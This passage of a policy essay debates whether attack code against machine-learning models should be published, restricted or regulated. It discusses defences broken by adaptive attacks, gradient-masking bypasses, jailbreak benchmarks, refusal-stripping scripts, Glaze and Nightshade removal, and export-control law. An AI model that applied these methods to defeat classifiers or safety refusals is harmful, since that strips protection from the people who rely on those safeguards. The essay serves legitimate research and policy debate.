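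Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argues that developers should let people use a model through a controlled, hosted service without giving them the files. The operator can check what users do, shut out those who break the rules and withdraw a function that turns out to be dangerous. Shevlane wrote about trained models, but an attack service could work the same way. A developer would submit a model, and the operator would run the attack on it and return the attack success rate but no code. The service would also have to withhold the adversarial examples, because attackers could otherwise use it to obtain them.

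Hosted use hinders researchers more than it first seems to, because a convincing test of a defence needs an adaptive attack, and researchers can't adapt code they can't read or change. The developer also has to trust the operator with the model. Hosting also no longer restricts access if the files leak. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service, and according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the parameters leaked 12 days later.

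Authors can publish their results but withhold the code. Nobody else can then check whether the attack works as claimed, and a company can pass off commercial secrecy as caution. Withholding code also fails when readers can replace what is missing. In 2019, Microsoft researchers released a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive, but users could find substitutes online. Shevlane concludes that partial disclosure can't allow good uses while preventing bad ones, because a user knows either too little to run the system or enough to do anything with it.

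### The staged release of GPT-2

GPT-2 is the best-known case of a developer delaying a release because of concerns about misuse, although it was a text generator rather than an attack tool. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. The 355-million-parameter version followed in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. In the meantime, four research organisations studied misuse, bias and the detection of generated text, with access through a legal agreement or a secure interface.

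OpenAI also looked for signs of misuse. Solaiman and colleagues divided potential attackers into three tiers: people with few skills, people able to build a malicious product, and well-funded groups such as those working for governments. They found some talk of misuse on public forums, mostly from people who didn't seem to understand the technology, and it had declined by May. They found no large-scale misuse and no clear sharing of malicious code, but acknowledged that this method can't detect the most capable groups.

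Meanwhile, two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published their version, partly to show that holding the model back was futile. A student in Munich also replicated it and planned to publish, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Solaiman and colleagues eventually accepted that secrecy would no longer work, since motivated people could replicate the results from what OpenAI had already described and released.

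The delayed release of GPT-2 is weak evidence for either side. The lack of misuse could mean that the delay worked or that the model was never very dangerous, and there was no comparison group to tell the two apart. The replications show that a delay of this kind lasts months rather than years, but skilled people did them, and nobody expected the delay to stop skilled people indefinitely.

### What authors withhold in 2026

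Researchers who publish jailbreaks now often withhold some of their material, but they don't agree on what to withhold. *JailBound* (2026) releases its code and overall results but withholds the prompts it generated, the records of attacks and the trained models. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) comes with both its code and a database of prompt templates, and restricts only the models' responses, many of them potentially harmful, to an encrypted folder for reviewers.

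MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium that produces AI benchmarks, took a much stricter approach. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then rewritten with jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The team published its scoring rules and error rates but withheld the prompts, templates and code, and did not say which attacks it had used. Authorised auditors and trusted researchers can see the evidence under controlled conditions, and one member organisation has reviewed the attack code. The team treated every disclosure as irreversible and judged it by the worst harm it could realistically cause.

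MLCommons restricts access to its attacks partly to prevent misuse and partly because developers could train their models to refuse the exact prompts in a public benchmark, which would raise their scores without making the models safer. The second reason is stronger here, because MLCommons took all its attacks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions. An attacker who reads widely could find the same techniques, though not as a tested, working collection. The restriction also makes it harder for outsiders to check the results. They have some reason to check, since MLCommons reports that its automated judge still makes more errors than its target allows and tends to label safe responses unsafe.

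Withholding prompts and withholding code guard against different attackers. Withholding prompts stops people who can only copy and paste, but the code that *JailBound* released can produce new prompts after developers have blocked the old ones. If the main worry is that flaws in models remain unfixed for years, withholding the code matters more.

### What conferences require

Conferences used to let authors largely decide whether to share their artefacts, meaning the code, data and models behind a paper. The big security conferences now expect authors to share them or justify not doing so. USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026), which sets the rules for its August 2026 security symposium, requires artefacts at submission. One accepted reason for an omission is to keep attackers from using a method "before defenses are deployed". According to secartifacts' *Submission instructions*,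 reviewers decide whether a reason is good enough, and authors who don't convince them must hand over the artefact or have their paper rejected. In its call for artefacts, USENIX mentions that authors might hold back exploits for flaws still unknown to the software's maker, but it expects them to publish the rest.

Under the same rules, researchers should report vulnerabilities to the responsible parties as soon as they discover them, unless they have a convincing argument for waiting. The most ethical course under these rules is sometimes not to publish finished research, or not to do the research at all.

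USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) for 2027 lists "adversarial risk" among the reasons for not sharing an artefact publicly. Authors should still show the artefact to reviewers in confidence if they can, and they must release everything that can be public for their paper to be accepted. The new wording no longer mentions defences. This makes sense for attacks on models, because an exception that lasts only until a defence exists might never end. However, the separate ethics appendix, which was compulsory in 2026, is now only strongly recommended.

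The 2026 *Call for Papers* for ACM CCS, another leading security conference, also accepts the risk of releasing "adversarial methods" too early as a reason for withholding material. It encourages authors to provide a partial or redacted version so that reviewers can still assess the method. Reviewers may reject a paper if a central claim depends on missing material and the authors haven't explained why it is missing.

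Machine learning venues address the risk of misuse through checklists. The checklist in *JailBound* includes a question about safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. Its examples include language models, image generators and scraped datasets, but not attack code, and authors are asked only to make a good-faith effort. An author could reasonably conclude that the question does not cover a script released without a model.

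Confidential review also restricts access to attack code, and it can fail. In January 2026, an attacker exploited a flaw in HotCRP, the website that handled submissions to CCS, and downloaded the papers and attachments of about 500 submissions (Kohler, 2026, *Security notice 202601*). Kohler, who runs the site, doesn't say whether any of them contained attack code. Even without the attachments, the papers could have led the attacker to some, because the conference asks authors to include an anonymous link to their artefacts.

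### The objection from reimplementation

The main objection to restricting attack code is that a competent reader of the paper can rebuild it with general-purpose software. If the paper is public, withholding the code seems to inconvenience honest researchers and delay a serious attacker by only a few days.

Supporters of restriction can accept nearly all of this. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that one should consider all potential wrongdoers, not just the most capable. Restricting attack code is still worthwhile if most potential attackers can't rebuild it themselves. In the marketplace example, the 50 sellers who could rebuild the attack will do so if it is profitable, but withholding the script keeps out the other 300.

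The reply is sound, but it depends on the middle group being large, and the size of that group has to be estimated from evidence about how much attack code helps real users. TheReply is weak for textbook methods, because CleverHans and similar libraries have been public for years and one more script hardly changes what anyone can do. The case for restriction is much stronger for new code that is already tuned to beat systems in use, when no defence is ready and the people who could build one can get the code privately.

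Coding agents weaken the reply further. The seller who wouldn't spend 40 hours rebuilding an attack might get an agent to do it from the paper with two hours of supervision. That would cost $30 of the seller's time, plus the price of using the agent, for a gain of $500. Withholding the script would then stop few people who have the paper and an agent that will write the code, so the obstacle would have to be the agent's refusal to write it.

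## The case for publishing attack code

Supporters of publication think that because attacks are easy to rebuild, withholding the code mostly affects people who want to test a system. A fraudster who can sell an attack to hundreds of sellers has good reason to spend 40 hours writing it, but a small shop that wants to check its image filter once usually doesn't, and neither does a journalist who doubts the filter maker's claims.

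Publishing an attack doesn't create the weakness either. The stop-sign model in the linear example would misread the altered photograph even if nobody had written about adversarial examples, and anyone might discover that. *Why I attack* (Carlini, 2024) describes an attack that copied part of a model behind ChatGPT for a few hundred dollars. Carlini and his co-authors told OpenAI, which fixed the problem before they published. A week later, another team published the same attack, which it had found independently. Keeping the attack secret would have gained very little time in this case, though one coincidence doesn't show that criminals were close behind.

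### The record of broken defences

The main evidence for publishing attack code is that many defences looked secure until an outsider attacked them properly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. One method trained a digit classifier with an extra label, "adversarial", alongside the digits 0 to 9. This classifier flagged 98.5% of the altered images that Carlini and Wagner made using an undefended classifier. They then ran the same attack directly on the defended classifier, and the attack succeeded every time, with changes to the images only about 10% larger on average. Of the ten methods, five added no protection against an attacker who knew about them, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

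The hardest method to beat ran each image through the network many times with random parts of the network switched off, and rejected an image if the network's answers varied too much. It still caught 60% of the altered images in Carlini and Wagner's first attack. They traced this to a badly scaled loss, and with a new one they fooled the method 98% of the time, though they had to change the images considerably more. They called this method the only one of the ten that was "not completely broken".

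*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from papers that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, had just accepted. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the paper's attacks bypassed six of those completely and one partly.

Suppose the stop-sign model in the linear example first rounds every input to the nearest 0.1. A rounding function is flat except where it jumps, so a framework computes a gradient of zero, which gives the attacker no direction. But rounding barely alters the picture, so the attacker can ignore it when computing the gradient and include it when computing the score. The gradient then gives the correct sign for all 10,000 inputs, as before. If the input values are evenly spread, a change of 0.06 moves about 60% of the rounded inputs by a full 0.1 and leaves the rest unchanged. The score still falls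 by about 10,000 × 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 6, so the defence does not weaken the attack.

Adversarial training held up in these tests. Under attack, a model that Mądry and colleagues had trained this way still classified 47% of small colour photographs correctly, roughly the accuracy they had claimed. Defenders can therefore use public attacks to learn which methods to keep as well as which to drop.

By 2020, nearly all authors were testing their defences with their own adaptive attacks, compared with almost none in 2017. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) still circumvented all thirteen of the recent defences it examined from the main machine learning conferences. The researchers did not try to reduce each model's accuracy to zero, but they found that most of the defences added no robustness. Their attacks used only well-known tools and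 were simpler than those in the original papers. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective, not including the twelve language-model defences that researchers beat in 2025.

### What running code adds

When a paper claims that a detector catches 98.5% of attacks, a reader without the code may suspect a weakness but can't demonstrate it. If a critic rebuilds the detector and claims that it fails, its authors can answer that the critic built it wrongly. Carlini and Wagner were open to this objection in 2017. They could not get the code for seven of the ten defences they studied, even by asking, so they had to rebuild those seven before attacking them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats the source code as the "definitive reference" for what a defence does, and recommends releasing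 the trained model with it.

Such disputes were easier to settle by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues attacked defenses from thirteen teams, all of which had published their code or supplied it on request. They offered each team attack code or adversarial examples to check. Twelve teams replied, and all of them acknowledged that the attacks worked.

Tramèr and colleagues then published their attack code, but they also warned about how people use such code. Researchers often ran an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, unchanged, on their own defence and concluded from its failure that their defence was safe. No single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences. The team therefore described how it had developed each attack, starting from its first guesses, which may have helped later testers more than the code did. Code also stops working as the software around it changes. Carlini and colleagues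 selected 211 papers on defences with public code, and after a few hours' effort on each, they got the code working for only 46.

Most of the broken defences existed only in research papers. Carlini recalls that hardly anyone was using machine learning models in 2018, so he saw little benefit in delaying publication. The record is good evidence that publishing attacks corrects false claims, but it is weak evidence about how much harm publishing them does when millions of people depend on the system under attack.

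### Endgame and Arsenal

Security companies are closer to systems in use. In February 2019, a week after OpenAI announced that it would hold back GPT-2, researchers at the security company Endgame defended their own releases in *Why we release our security research*. Endgame became part of Elastic later that year, and the piece is now Elastic's. As a matter of principle, the researchers invited people with no stake in a release to argue beforehand about the worst that could happen. They told affected parties early, gave them time to respond, and expected public criticism afterwards. They also gave other researchers the benefit of the doubt, whether those researchers released or withheld their work.

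Endgame's researchers released a program that used reinforcement learning to alter malicious files until an antivirus model no longer recognised them. They gave several reasons for publishing it: the model under attack resembled commercial products but copied none of them, a real attacker would have needed to do a lot of extra work, and there were easier ways to get past antivirus software. They also published the best defence they knew. Their second release, EMBER, contained a dataset and a working malware detector, which showed attackers how a modern detector is built. The researchers judged that defenders would gain more from studying it than attackers would. These were the company's judgements about its own work, and it offered no figures on misuse.

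Endgame's researchers did not want everything released. They worried about programs that generate convincing text or faces, because these exploit human perception, which can't be patched. They proposed a review process for dangerous models, and thought GPT-2 should probably be kept from unskilled attackers even though governments could reproduce it. Their view on that point is close to Shevlane and Dafoe's.

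Microsoft and MITRE made attacks even easier to run. MITRE (2023) announced Arsenal, a plug-in that connects Microsoft's attack library Counterfit to CALDERA, a platform on which security staff rehearse intrusions. With Arsenal, staff could imitate attacks on machine learning systems without a deep background in machine learning. A bank's security team, for example, could attack its own fraud detector and its network in the same exercise. At launch, the plug-in had only a limited number of attack profiles.

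A tool like this replaces skill, so it could help some of the 300 sellers who can run a script but not write one. It helps defenders more if they run the tests and can act on the results. A shop whose image filter fails can send doubtful listings to a member of staff, limit uploads per account, or buy a different filter, even though nobody knows how to repair the one it has. The case for publication is strongest when defenders can test and respond in this way.

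### Attacks by the people a system judges

Sometimes the attacker deserves more sympathy than the system's owner. Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, point out that a facial recognition system can't distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber, and that a defence against one works against the other. Photographers could alter pictures of a protest so that software can't identify the people in them. Someone who suspects that a company trained a face recognition model on their photograph could use membership inference, an attack that tests whether a given record was in the training data, to find out whether they have grounds to sue.

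Attacks can also show how a system makes its decisions. Suppose the lender's formula has a third term, w₃x₃, where x₃ is 1 for applicants from a certain district and 0 for everyone else. A campaign group sends two applications that differ only in x₃ and compares the values of log(p / (1 − p)). The difference is w₃, and unless it is zero, the lender treats applicants differently depending on where they live. A lender that blocked such queries to protect its model would also block this check. Albert and colleagues think that extracting a model may be one of the only ways to find out whether it uses race or gender.

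Model owners can also use attack methods to protect their models. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (Al-Maliki, Qayyum and colleagues, 2023) describes developers who plant a backdoor in their own model as a watermark. If a suspected copy gives the planted answer to the secret trigger, the developer has evidence of theft.

Albert and colleagues write mainly about defences and the companies that sell them, so their argument supports publishing attack code only indirectly. Some of their recommendations even favour restricting it. They want toolkits that log their own use and stop working when someone misuses them, which nobody can enforce once people can download and edit the code. They also imagine an arms race in which protesters wear adversarial clothing and a surveillance state responds by strengthening its cameras with AdvBox, a public toolkit from Baidu that generates adversarial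 examples. Here the published attack code helps the government. Protesters have fewer experts, so they have more to gain from code that is ready to run. But the state can also switch methods, and in the imagined case it eventually stops using faces and identifies people by their irises or their walk.

### Fawkes, Glaze and Nightshade

Several free tools put attack methods in the hands of ordinary people. Fawkes, released in 2020, makes slight changes to photographs so that a facial recognition model trained on them learns the wrong features. Glaze does something similar for artists, who worry that people will train an image generator on their pictures and produce imitations. If E is the part of the generator that turns a picture into numbers, x is the artist's picture, and x′ is a version of it in a very different style, Glaze searches for a change δ roughly as follows:

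minimise over δ: ‖E(x + δ) − E(x′)‖, with δ too small for people to notice

This is a targeted evasion attack in which the target is a wrong style instead of a wrong label. A person sees a charcoal portrait, but the model represents it as something closer to abstract art. Nightshade is a poisoning attack. It is meant to make a model that trains on the picture associate the artist's style with unrelated things (University of Cambridge, 2025).

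These tools have performed poorly in tests. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested Glaze and two similar tools on the work of ten artists. The researchers trained one image generator on protected pictures and another on unprotected ones, then asked paid online workers which results looked better and which were closer to the artist's style. If protection made no difference, workers would prefer the first generator's pictures 50% of the time. When the researchers first added random noise to the protected pictures and ran them through an ordinary upscaling program, the median preference for the first generator was above 40% for every tool. Without this cleaning, the figure for Glaze was 30%, whereas its makers' own tests implied 10% at most. Hönig and colleagues had only used a different standard training script.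 The workers were not artists, who might have noticed more, but many people who buy art are not artists either.

The Glaze team keeps the program's source code closed "to raise the bar for adaptive attacks", but this did not stop Hönig and colleagues, who ran the published Windows program without seeing its code. Access to attack code can also help testers measure a protection more accurately. The Glaze team first wrote its own version of the attack from a description. When Hönig and colleagues shared their code, the team found that it produced better pictures, so the earlier tests had made the protection look stronger than it was.

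Hönig and colleagues consider these tools worse than no protection if they persuade artists that posting is safe. The Glaze team disagrees, comparing its program to spam filters and antivirus software, which are useful even though attackers keep finding ways around them. It also says the cleaning damages textured pictures, and it released a stronger version, Glaze 2.1, within days of the paper. But while an updated spam filter protects all later mail, a Glaze update can't strengthen the protection on pictures that someone has already saved. Carlini and Tramèr, two of Hönig's co-authors, had raised this objection to tools like Fawkes in a 2021 paper.

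*LightShed* (2025), by Foerster, Behrouzi and Rieger, reported a program that recognised 99.98% of Nightshade images without flagging any clean ones, and could then remove the poison. The program is trained on pairs of pictures before and after protection. Anyone can make such pairs by running a public protection tool on their own pictures, as *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) explains, so releasing the tool to artists also gives its opponents training data. The attack in the second paper needs no such pairs, because it removes protection with image models that people already use for ordinary editing. Foerster told the University of Cambridge that artists needed to know they were still at risk.

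Newer tools do better under narrower tests. *MIRAGE* (2026) alters photographs so that commercial image editors mistakenly refuse to edit them. On 48 photographs, it worked at least 72% of the time after most simple changes, such as blurring or cropping, but only about 56% of the time on one editor after the attacker cleaned the photograph with a downloadable model. The protection in *VETO* (2026) carries over from one image editor to several variants from the same family, though changes to the picture remain a known difficulty. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring protection to survive both cleaning and a switch to an editor its designers did not plan for.

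### Flaws that nobody can repair

Carlini decides when to publish an attack based on whether anyone can repair the flaw. If the system's owner can, he gives the owner time to do so, as with an attack that recovered training data from ChatGPT, which he reported to OpenAI 90 days before publishing. If nobody can, he publishes at once, because a delay lets more people come to rely on something broken. Shevlane and Dafoe see such flaws as a reason against publishing, since attackers can go on using the method for years.

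Whether to publish an attack depends on whether the people at risk can use the warning. Suppose that artists have posted 300,000 protected pictures and add 1,000 a day, and that someone will eventually publish a way to remove the protection. Copyists can save the pictures and wait, so the first 300,000 will lose their protection whatever researchers do, and each day of silence adds another 1,000. Artists who hear about the attack can stop posting. Carlini kept quiet for four years about a flaw that let him change other students' enrolment at Berkeley. The system's builders were gone and the students had no other way to enrol, so a warning would have helped only attackers.

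Open-weight models that people have already downloaded can fit either case. If the small shop's image filter is one of these models, publication lets the shop test it and replace it. The argument for publication is weakest when a script strips the refusals from a downloaded language model. The people who run the script own their copies and want the refusals gone, and the developer can't recall those copies, so nobody who hears the warning can prevent the harm.

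Supporters of publishing attack code argue that withholding an attack can't make a released model safe, and that other developers need to know about the flaw before they release the next one. Carlini makes this argument for promptly publishing attacks that recover private training data from released models, since someone else may otherwise train a model on private records and release it too. This is a good reason to publish the finding, but a weaker reason to publish a finished script. Tramèr and colleagues privately offered their code or adversarial examples to teams whose defences they had broken, and this convinced nearly all of them. Public code also reaches defenders whom nobody would think to contact, but they have little use for a script that strips refusals. A shop that runs a language model behind its website learns almost nothing from such a script, since its customers can't edit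 the shop's copy of the model.

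## The case for regulating purpose and conduct instead of tools

A shop can test its image filter with the same script that a seller uses to hide a banned product from it. One response is to leave the script unrestricted and act against the seller. On this view, the law should restrict harmful uses and dangerous customers and punish people who intend harm, whatever software they use. Much of the experience with this approach comes from export control, where officials have tried for over a decade to write rules for software that both attackers and defenders use.

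### The machinist's shop

Flynn (2020), writing for a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied this view to AI software in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, while the US government was considering which parts of AI to control. He compared general-purpose AI libraries to a machinist's shop, where people make specialised tools. A library like PyTorch does nothing useful until someone writes a program with it and trains that program on data. Many of the algorithms in these libraries are decades old, and anyone can read about them.

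Flynn expected controls on general-purpose machine learning libraries to fail because the companies that own them give them away on purpose. Unlike companies that sell software, they have little reason to fight piracy. They want as many users as possible, because outsiders improve the code for free and new employees arrive already knowing how to use it. Controls would also do harm, because developers in different countries build these libraries together online. Flynn compared the likely result to American researchers mailing encyclopedias to one another while everyone else used Wikipedia. Small companies would struggle most with the paperwork, and foreign researchers might go elsewhere.

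Flynn thought specialised software was easier to control because it costs a lot to build and its makers earn money by selling it, so they already try to limit copying. US export law covered some of it in 2020, including software "specially designed" for producing or using controlled goods. For the rest, Flynn favoured end-use controls, which depend on what the buyer will do with a product, and end-user controls, which depend on who the buyer is. Under such rules, a company might be free to sell a face recognition program to an airline but need a licence to sell it to a police force that tracks dissidents.

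Flynn was writing about exports to China, so the argument needs adjusting for attack tools. An attack library is specialised, but its developers give it away so that others can test their models. People could therefore get around controls on it for the same reason they could get around controls on PyTorch. Flynn also assumed that a trained system performs one narrow task, which is no longer true of the most capable systems. A coding agent can write both tax software and attacks. It is as general as PyTorch, but its developer can refuse to serve particular customers.

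Flynn's discussion of hardware suggests asking more generally whether buyers could make the controlled item themselves. A single company makes the most advanced machines for printing computer chips, producing a few dozen a year at $116 million each, so a buyer who can't get one has no substitute. Chips are easier to replace. When export controls stopped Intel from supplying processors for a Chinese supercomputer, its builders used Chinese processors instead, and the supercomputer became the fastest in the world. Attack code is far easier to replace than either, since a skilled reader can rebuild the marketplace script from a paper in about 40 hours.

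### The 2013 definition of intrusion software

The best-documented attempt to control attack software involved conventional hacking tools. In December 2013, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement among some forty countries on exports of weapons and dual-use goods, added controls connected with "intrusion software". They did so after reports that governments in Bahrain, Libya and elsewhere had used Western surveillance products against their own citizens. They were worried about products such as FinFisher and Hacking Team's Remote Control System, which let police and intelligence agencies spy on people through their computers.

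Under the definition reproduced by the digital rights group EFF (2015), intrusion software had to be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. It also had to extract or change data, or divert a program from its normal path to make it run instructions from outside. The members controlled products specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

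Each country decides for itself how to apply the agreed list. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, note that members can't veto one another's exports and that a company may be able to use a foreign subsidiary to supply what it can't export from home. Brazil, China and Israel were not members at the time, so the agreement did not bind their governments. A non-member can still write the list into its own law, as Israel has done.

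### The US proposal of 2015

On 20 May 2015, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a version that went further than the agreement. It would have expressly covered penetration testing products, which companies use to attack their own networks, and proprietary research on software flaws. A BIS official added that the bureau would normally refuse licences for products with "zero-day" capabilities, which exploit flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. EFF objected that a researcher's demonstration of such a flaw may be the same code as a criminal product, the only difference being that the product is for sale.

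Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, told BIS that the wording also covered sandboxes, the sealed environments in which analysts run captured malware to see what it does. Sandboxes are designed to communicate with intrusion software. The definition also covered students' solutions to exercises and competitions in which they break into deliberately weak programs. It covered a Cisco tool that helped victims of a ransomware program recover their files by defeating the ransomware's defences and extracting the key. Even a harmless demonstration that makes Windows open its calculator would count, because it makes a program run instructions supplied from outside.

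In response to this kind of criticism, BIS said that researchers could still exchange samples of malicious code. Bratus answered that researchers also need to explain to one another why an attack works and how to find others like it. The proposal would have controlled these explanations. Sharing controlled information with a foreign graduate student in the United States counts as an export. Researchers could avoid the controls by publishing, but some of Bratus's work on electrical grid equipment depended on confidentiality agreements with manufacturers.

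A similar control on programs "specially designed" to generate adversarial examples would apply both to people who attack models and to developers who need those examples for adversarial training, a defence against such attacks.

BIS received almost 300 comments on its proposal and agreed to rewrite it soon after the comment period closed on 20 July. Nate Cardozo, a lawyer at EFF, said in Threatpost's *Unusual Re-Do of US Wassenaar Rules Applauded* that BIS had misunderstood the market. FinFisher and Hacking Team relied mostly on old exploits and on tricking people, so a rule aimed at zero-days would have burdened researchers without affecting these companies much. Cardozo wanted the rules to name the end uses and end users they controlled.

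### The narrower rule of 2021

BIS went back to the Wassenaar members instead of issuing a revised proposal, and in December 2017 they published three changes. They changed the wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software to "command and control", which probably leaves out a sandbox that only runs malware and watches it. They also exempted technology exchanged to report a vulnerability or respond to an incident, and products limited to basic software updates.

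BIS adopted the new text in October 2021, eight years after the original agreement. According to BIS's *Information Security Controls* (2021), an exception in the rule lets exporters send the controlled items to most countries without a licence. It doesn't cover embargoed countries, and it mostly excludes government customers in a longer list of countries. It also excludes private customers in some of these countries, including China, unless they are banks, insurers, hospitals or subsidiaries of American companies, or need the item to report a vulnerability or respond to an incident.

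Exporters also can't rely on the exception if they know or have reason to know that someone will use the item against a computer system without the owner's permission. For example, an American company could send a penetration testing program to a foreign bank without a licence, but not if the bank had said it wanted to break into a competitor's network. BIS calculated that 120 of the 980 shipments made in 2020 under the existing categories affected by the rule would have needed a licence. It had no direct data for the new categories.

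This is close to what Cardozo asked for, though the rule still starts from a list of controlled products before considering the customer and the use. BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* confirm that exploits themselves are not on the list. The rule protects researchers much better than the 2015 proposal would have. It also relies heavily on what exporters know about their customers, and dishonest customers won't disclose what they plan to do with a product.

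Most attacks on machine learning models seem to fall outside the definition of intrusion software. An altered photograph of a stop sign isn't software, and the classifier that misreads it still runs as programmed. A prompt injection comes closer because it gets an assistant to follow outside instructions, but the assistant still processes the text normally. The clearest overlap is malware. Endgame's program disguised malicious files to get them past an antivirus model, so if those files stole data, the program was arguably specially designed to generate intrusion software. But Endgame released the program publicly, which takes it outside US export rules.

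### The exclusion for published software

These export rules do not cover software and technical information that is "published" as the US regulations define the term. They therefore do not apply to PyTorch, CleverHans or most of the attack code released with research papers, regardless of who downloads the code or why. The Wassenaar members also meant to exclude basic scientific research and software that is generally available to the public. In 2015, EFF warned that limits on sharing vulnerability research could conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech.

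Under the exclusion, a researcher who puts a controlled program online for everyone, criminals included, needs no licence, but one who thinks the program is too dangerous to publish and sends it privately to a single colleague abroad might need one. The exemption for reporting vulnerabilities removes much of this burden on cautious researchers, but only when the exchange fits its terms. Bratus had noticed a similar problem with the private courses that speakers teach at security conferences, since their materials are too detailed for a public talk and usually stay unpublished.

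Export control therefore can't do much to restrict attack code. It doesn't cover published code, and it may discourage the limited sharing that supporters of restriction recommend as a compromise. For people who would rather regulate conduct, the exclusion of published code is mostly an advantage, because it keeps general-purpose libraries and research code out of a licensing system that wasn't designed for them.

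### The control on model weights

In January 2025, BIS tried to control some AI models directly by requiring a licence to export the weights, or learned parameters, of the most advanced closed models to any country. The rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), argued that weights were practical to control because they are expensive to produce, while a model's design is often public or easy to work out. BIS also feared that models sent to friendly countries would be stolen or passed on.

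According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, the control applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, a level that BIS believed no existing model had reached. It didn't apply to published weights, or to closed models less powerful than the most powerful published one, as measured by training operations. The threshold would therefore have risen whenever someone published a more powerful model.

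As a defense against attacks on models, these limits covered the wrong weights. They applied to closed weights, which attackers can't examine, but not to published weights, which give everyone white-box access, including people who want to remove a model's refusals or use it as a surrogate for another system. BIS was trying to keep powerful models from rival governments, not to make models harder to attack, and a developer could have escaped the control altogether by publishing the weights.

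The control never took practical effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The department formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the new rule removed the control on model weights and replaced worldwide licensing of advanced chips with more targeted controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also reports that the control on weights is gone.

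The November rule includes an unusually clear end-use control. Exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of remote computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. They must be able to show how the data centre checks its customers, and if it won't provide enough information, exporters are presumed to have that knowledge. Computing used exclusively to recommend products or content to customers is exempt if someone files a report on it. Whether a chip needs a licence can therefore depend on what the customer computes.

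### The letters of June 2026

The Commerce Department controlled two models by letter after the decision not to enforce the weights rule but before the rule was formally rescinded. On 12 June 2026, it told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, or Fable, a version with extra safeguards for public use. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amazon had told the government about a jailbreak that gave Fable's users abilities like those of Mythos. Anthropic called the jailbreaks simple and said that other public models had similar ones.

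Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* describes the letter's legal basis as novel. The department relied partly on its power to control emerging technologies and partly on an end-use rule against exports for foreign military intelligence. But Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. The department allowed some trusted partners to use Mythos again on 26 June, and on 30 June Anthropic announced that the controls on both models had been lifted.

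Access to Fable returned the next day with additional safeguards. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, published in July, describes Mythos as still limited to approved American institutions. It also notes that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules. Researchers could read and criticise the 2015 proposal before it took effect, but nobody outside the government and the company had that chance in 2026.

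An end-use rule works only if the supplier can tell users apart. A chip exporter can spend several weeks asking a data centre about its customers, but Anthropic had to decide almost immediately about everyone using its models. A rule aimed at foreign military intelligence therefore also shut out American programmers. The jailbreak prompted the letter, but the department restricted the model rather than the people who might use the jailbreak.

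### When attacking a model breaks the law

Anti-hacking law is meant to deal with conduct, but it fits attacks on models only loosely. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) examines two offences under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law on hacking. The first is obtaining information by accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond the access one has. The second is knowingly sending a program, command or information to a computer and intentionally damaging it. Companies and individuals who suffer a loss can also sue under the Act.

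Siva Kumar and colleagues imagined a customer querying an image recognition service under terms of use modelled on Google's. They think neither offence is likely to apply if the customer sends altered images that the model misclassifies, because the customer gets past no password or other barrier, the terms don't forbid the queries, and the system and its data remain intact. By this reasoning, a seller who gets a banned product past a marketplace's filter probably hasn't hacked anything, even if selling the product is a crime.

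Poisoning seems closer to damage, because it changes the system that other people use. The spammers who tried to corrupt Gmail's filter wanted it to work worse, and the law defines damage to include harm to the "integrity" of a program or its data. Courts have also applied the damage provision to bulk email that overwhelmed the receiving system.

Copying a model is harder to classify. In 2020, three federal appeals courts, whose regions include New York and California, counted users as exceeding authorised access only if they got around a technical barrier. A customer who only sends ordinary queries does not do this. For four other appeals courts, whose regions include Illinois and Texas, breaking a website's terms of use could be enough. Such terms often forbid reverse engineering, but Siva Kumar and colleagues doubted that a court would punish someone for drawing conclusions from legitimate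 answers.

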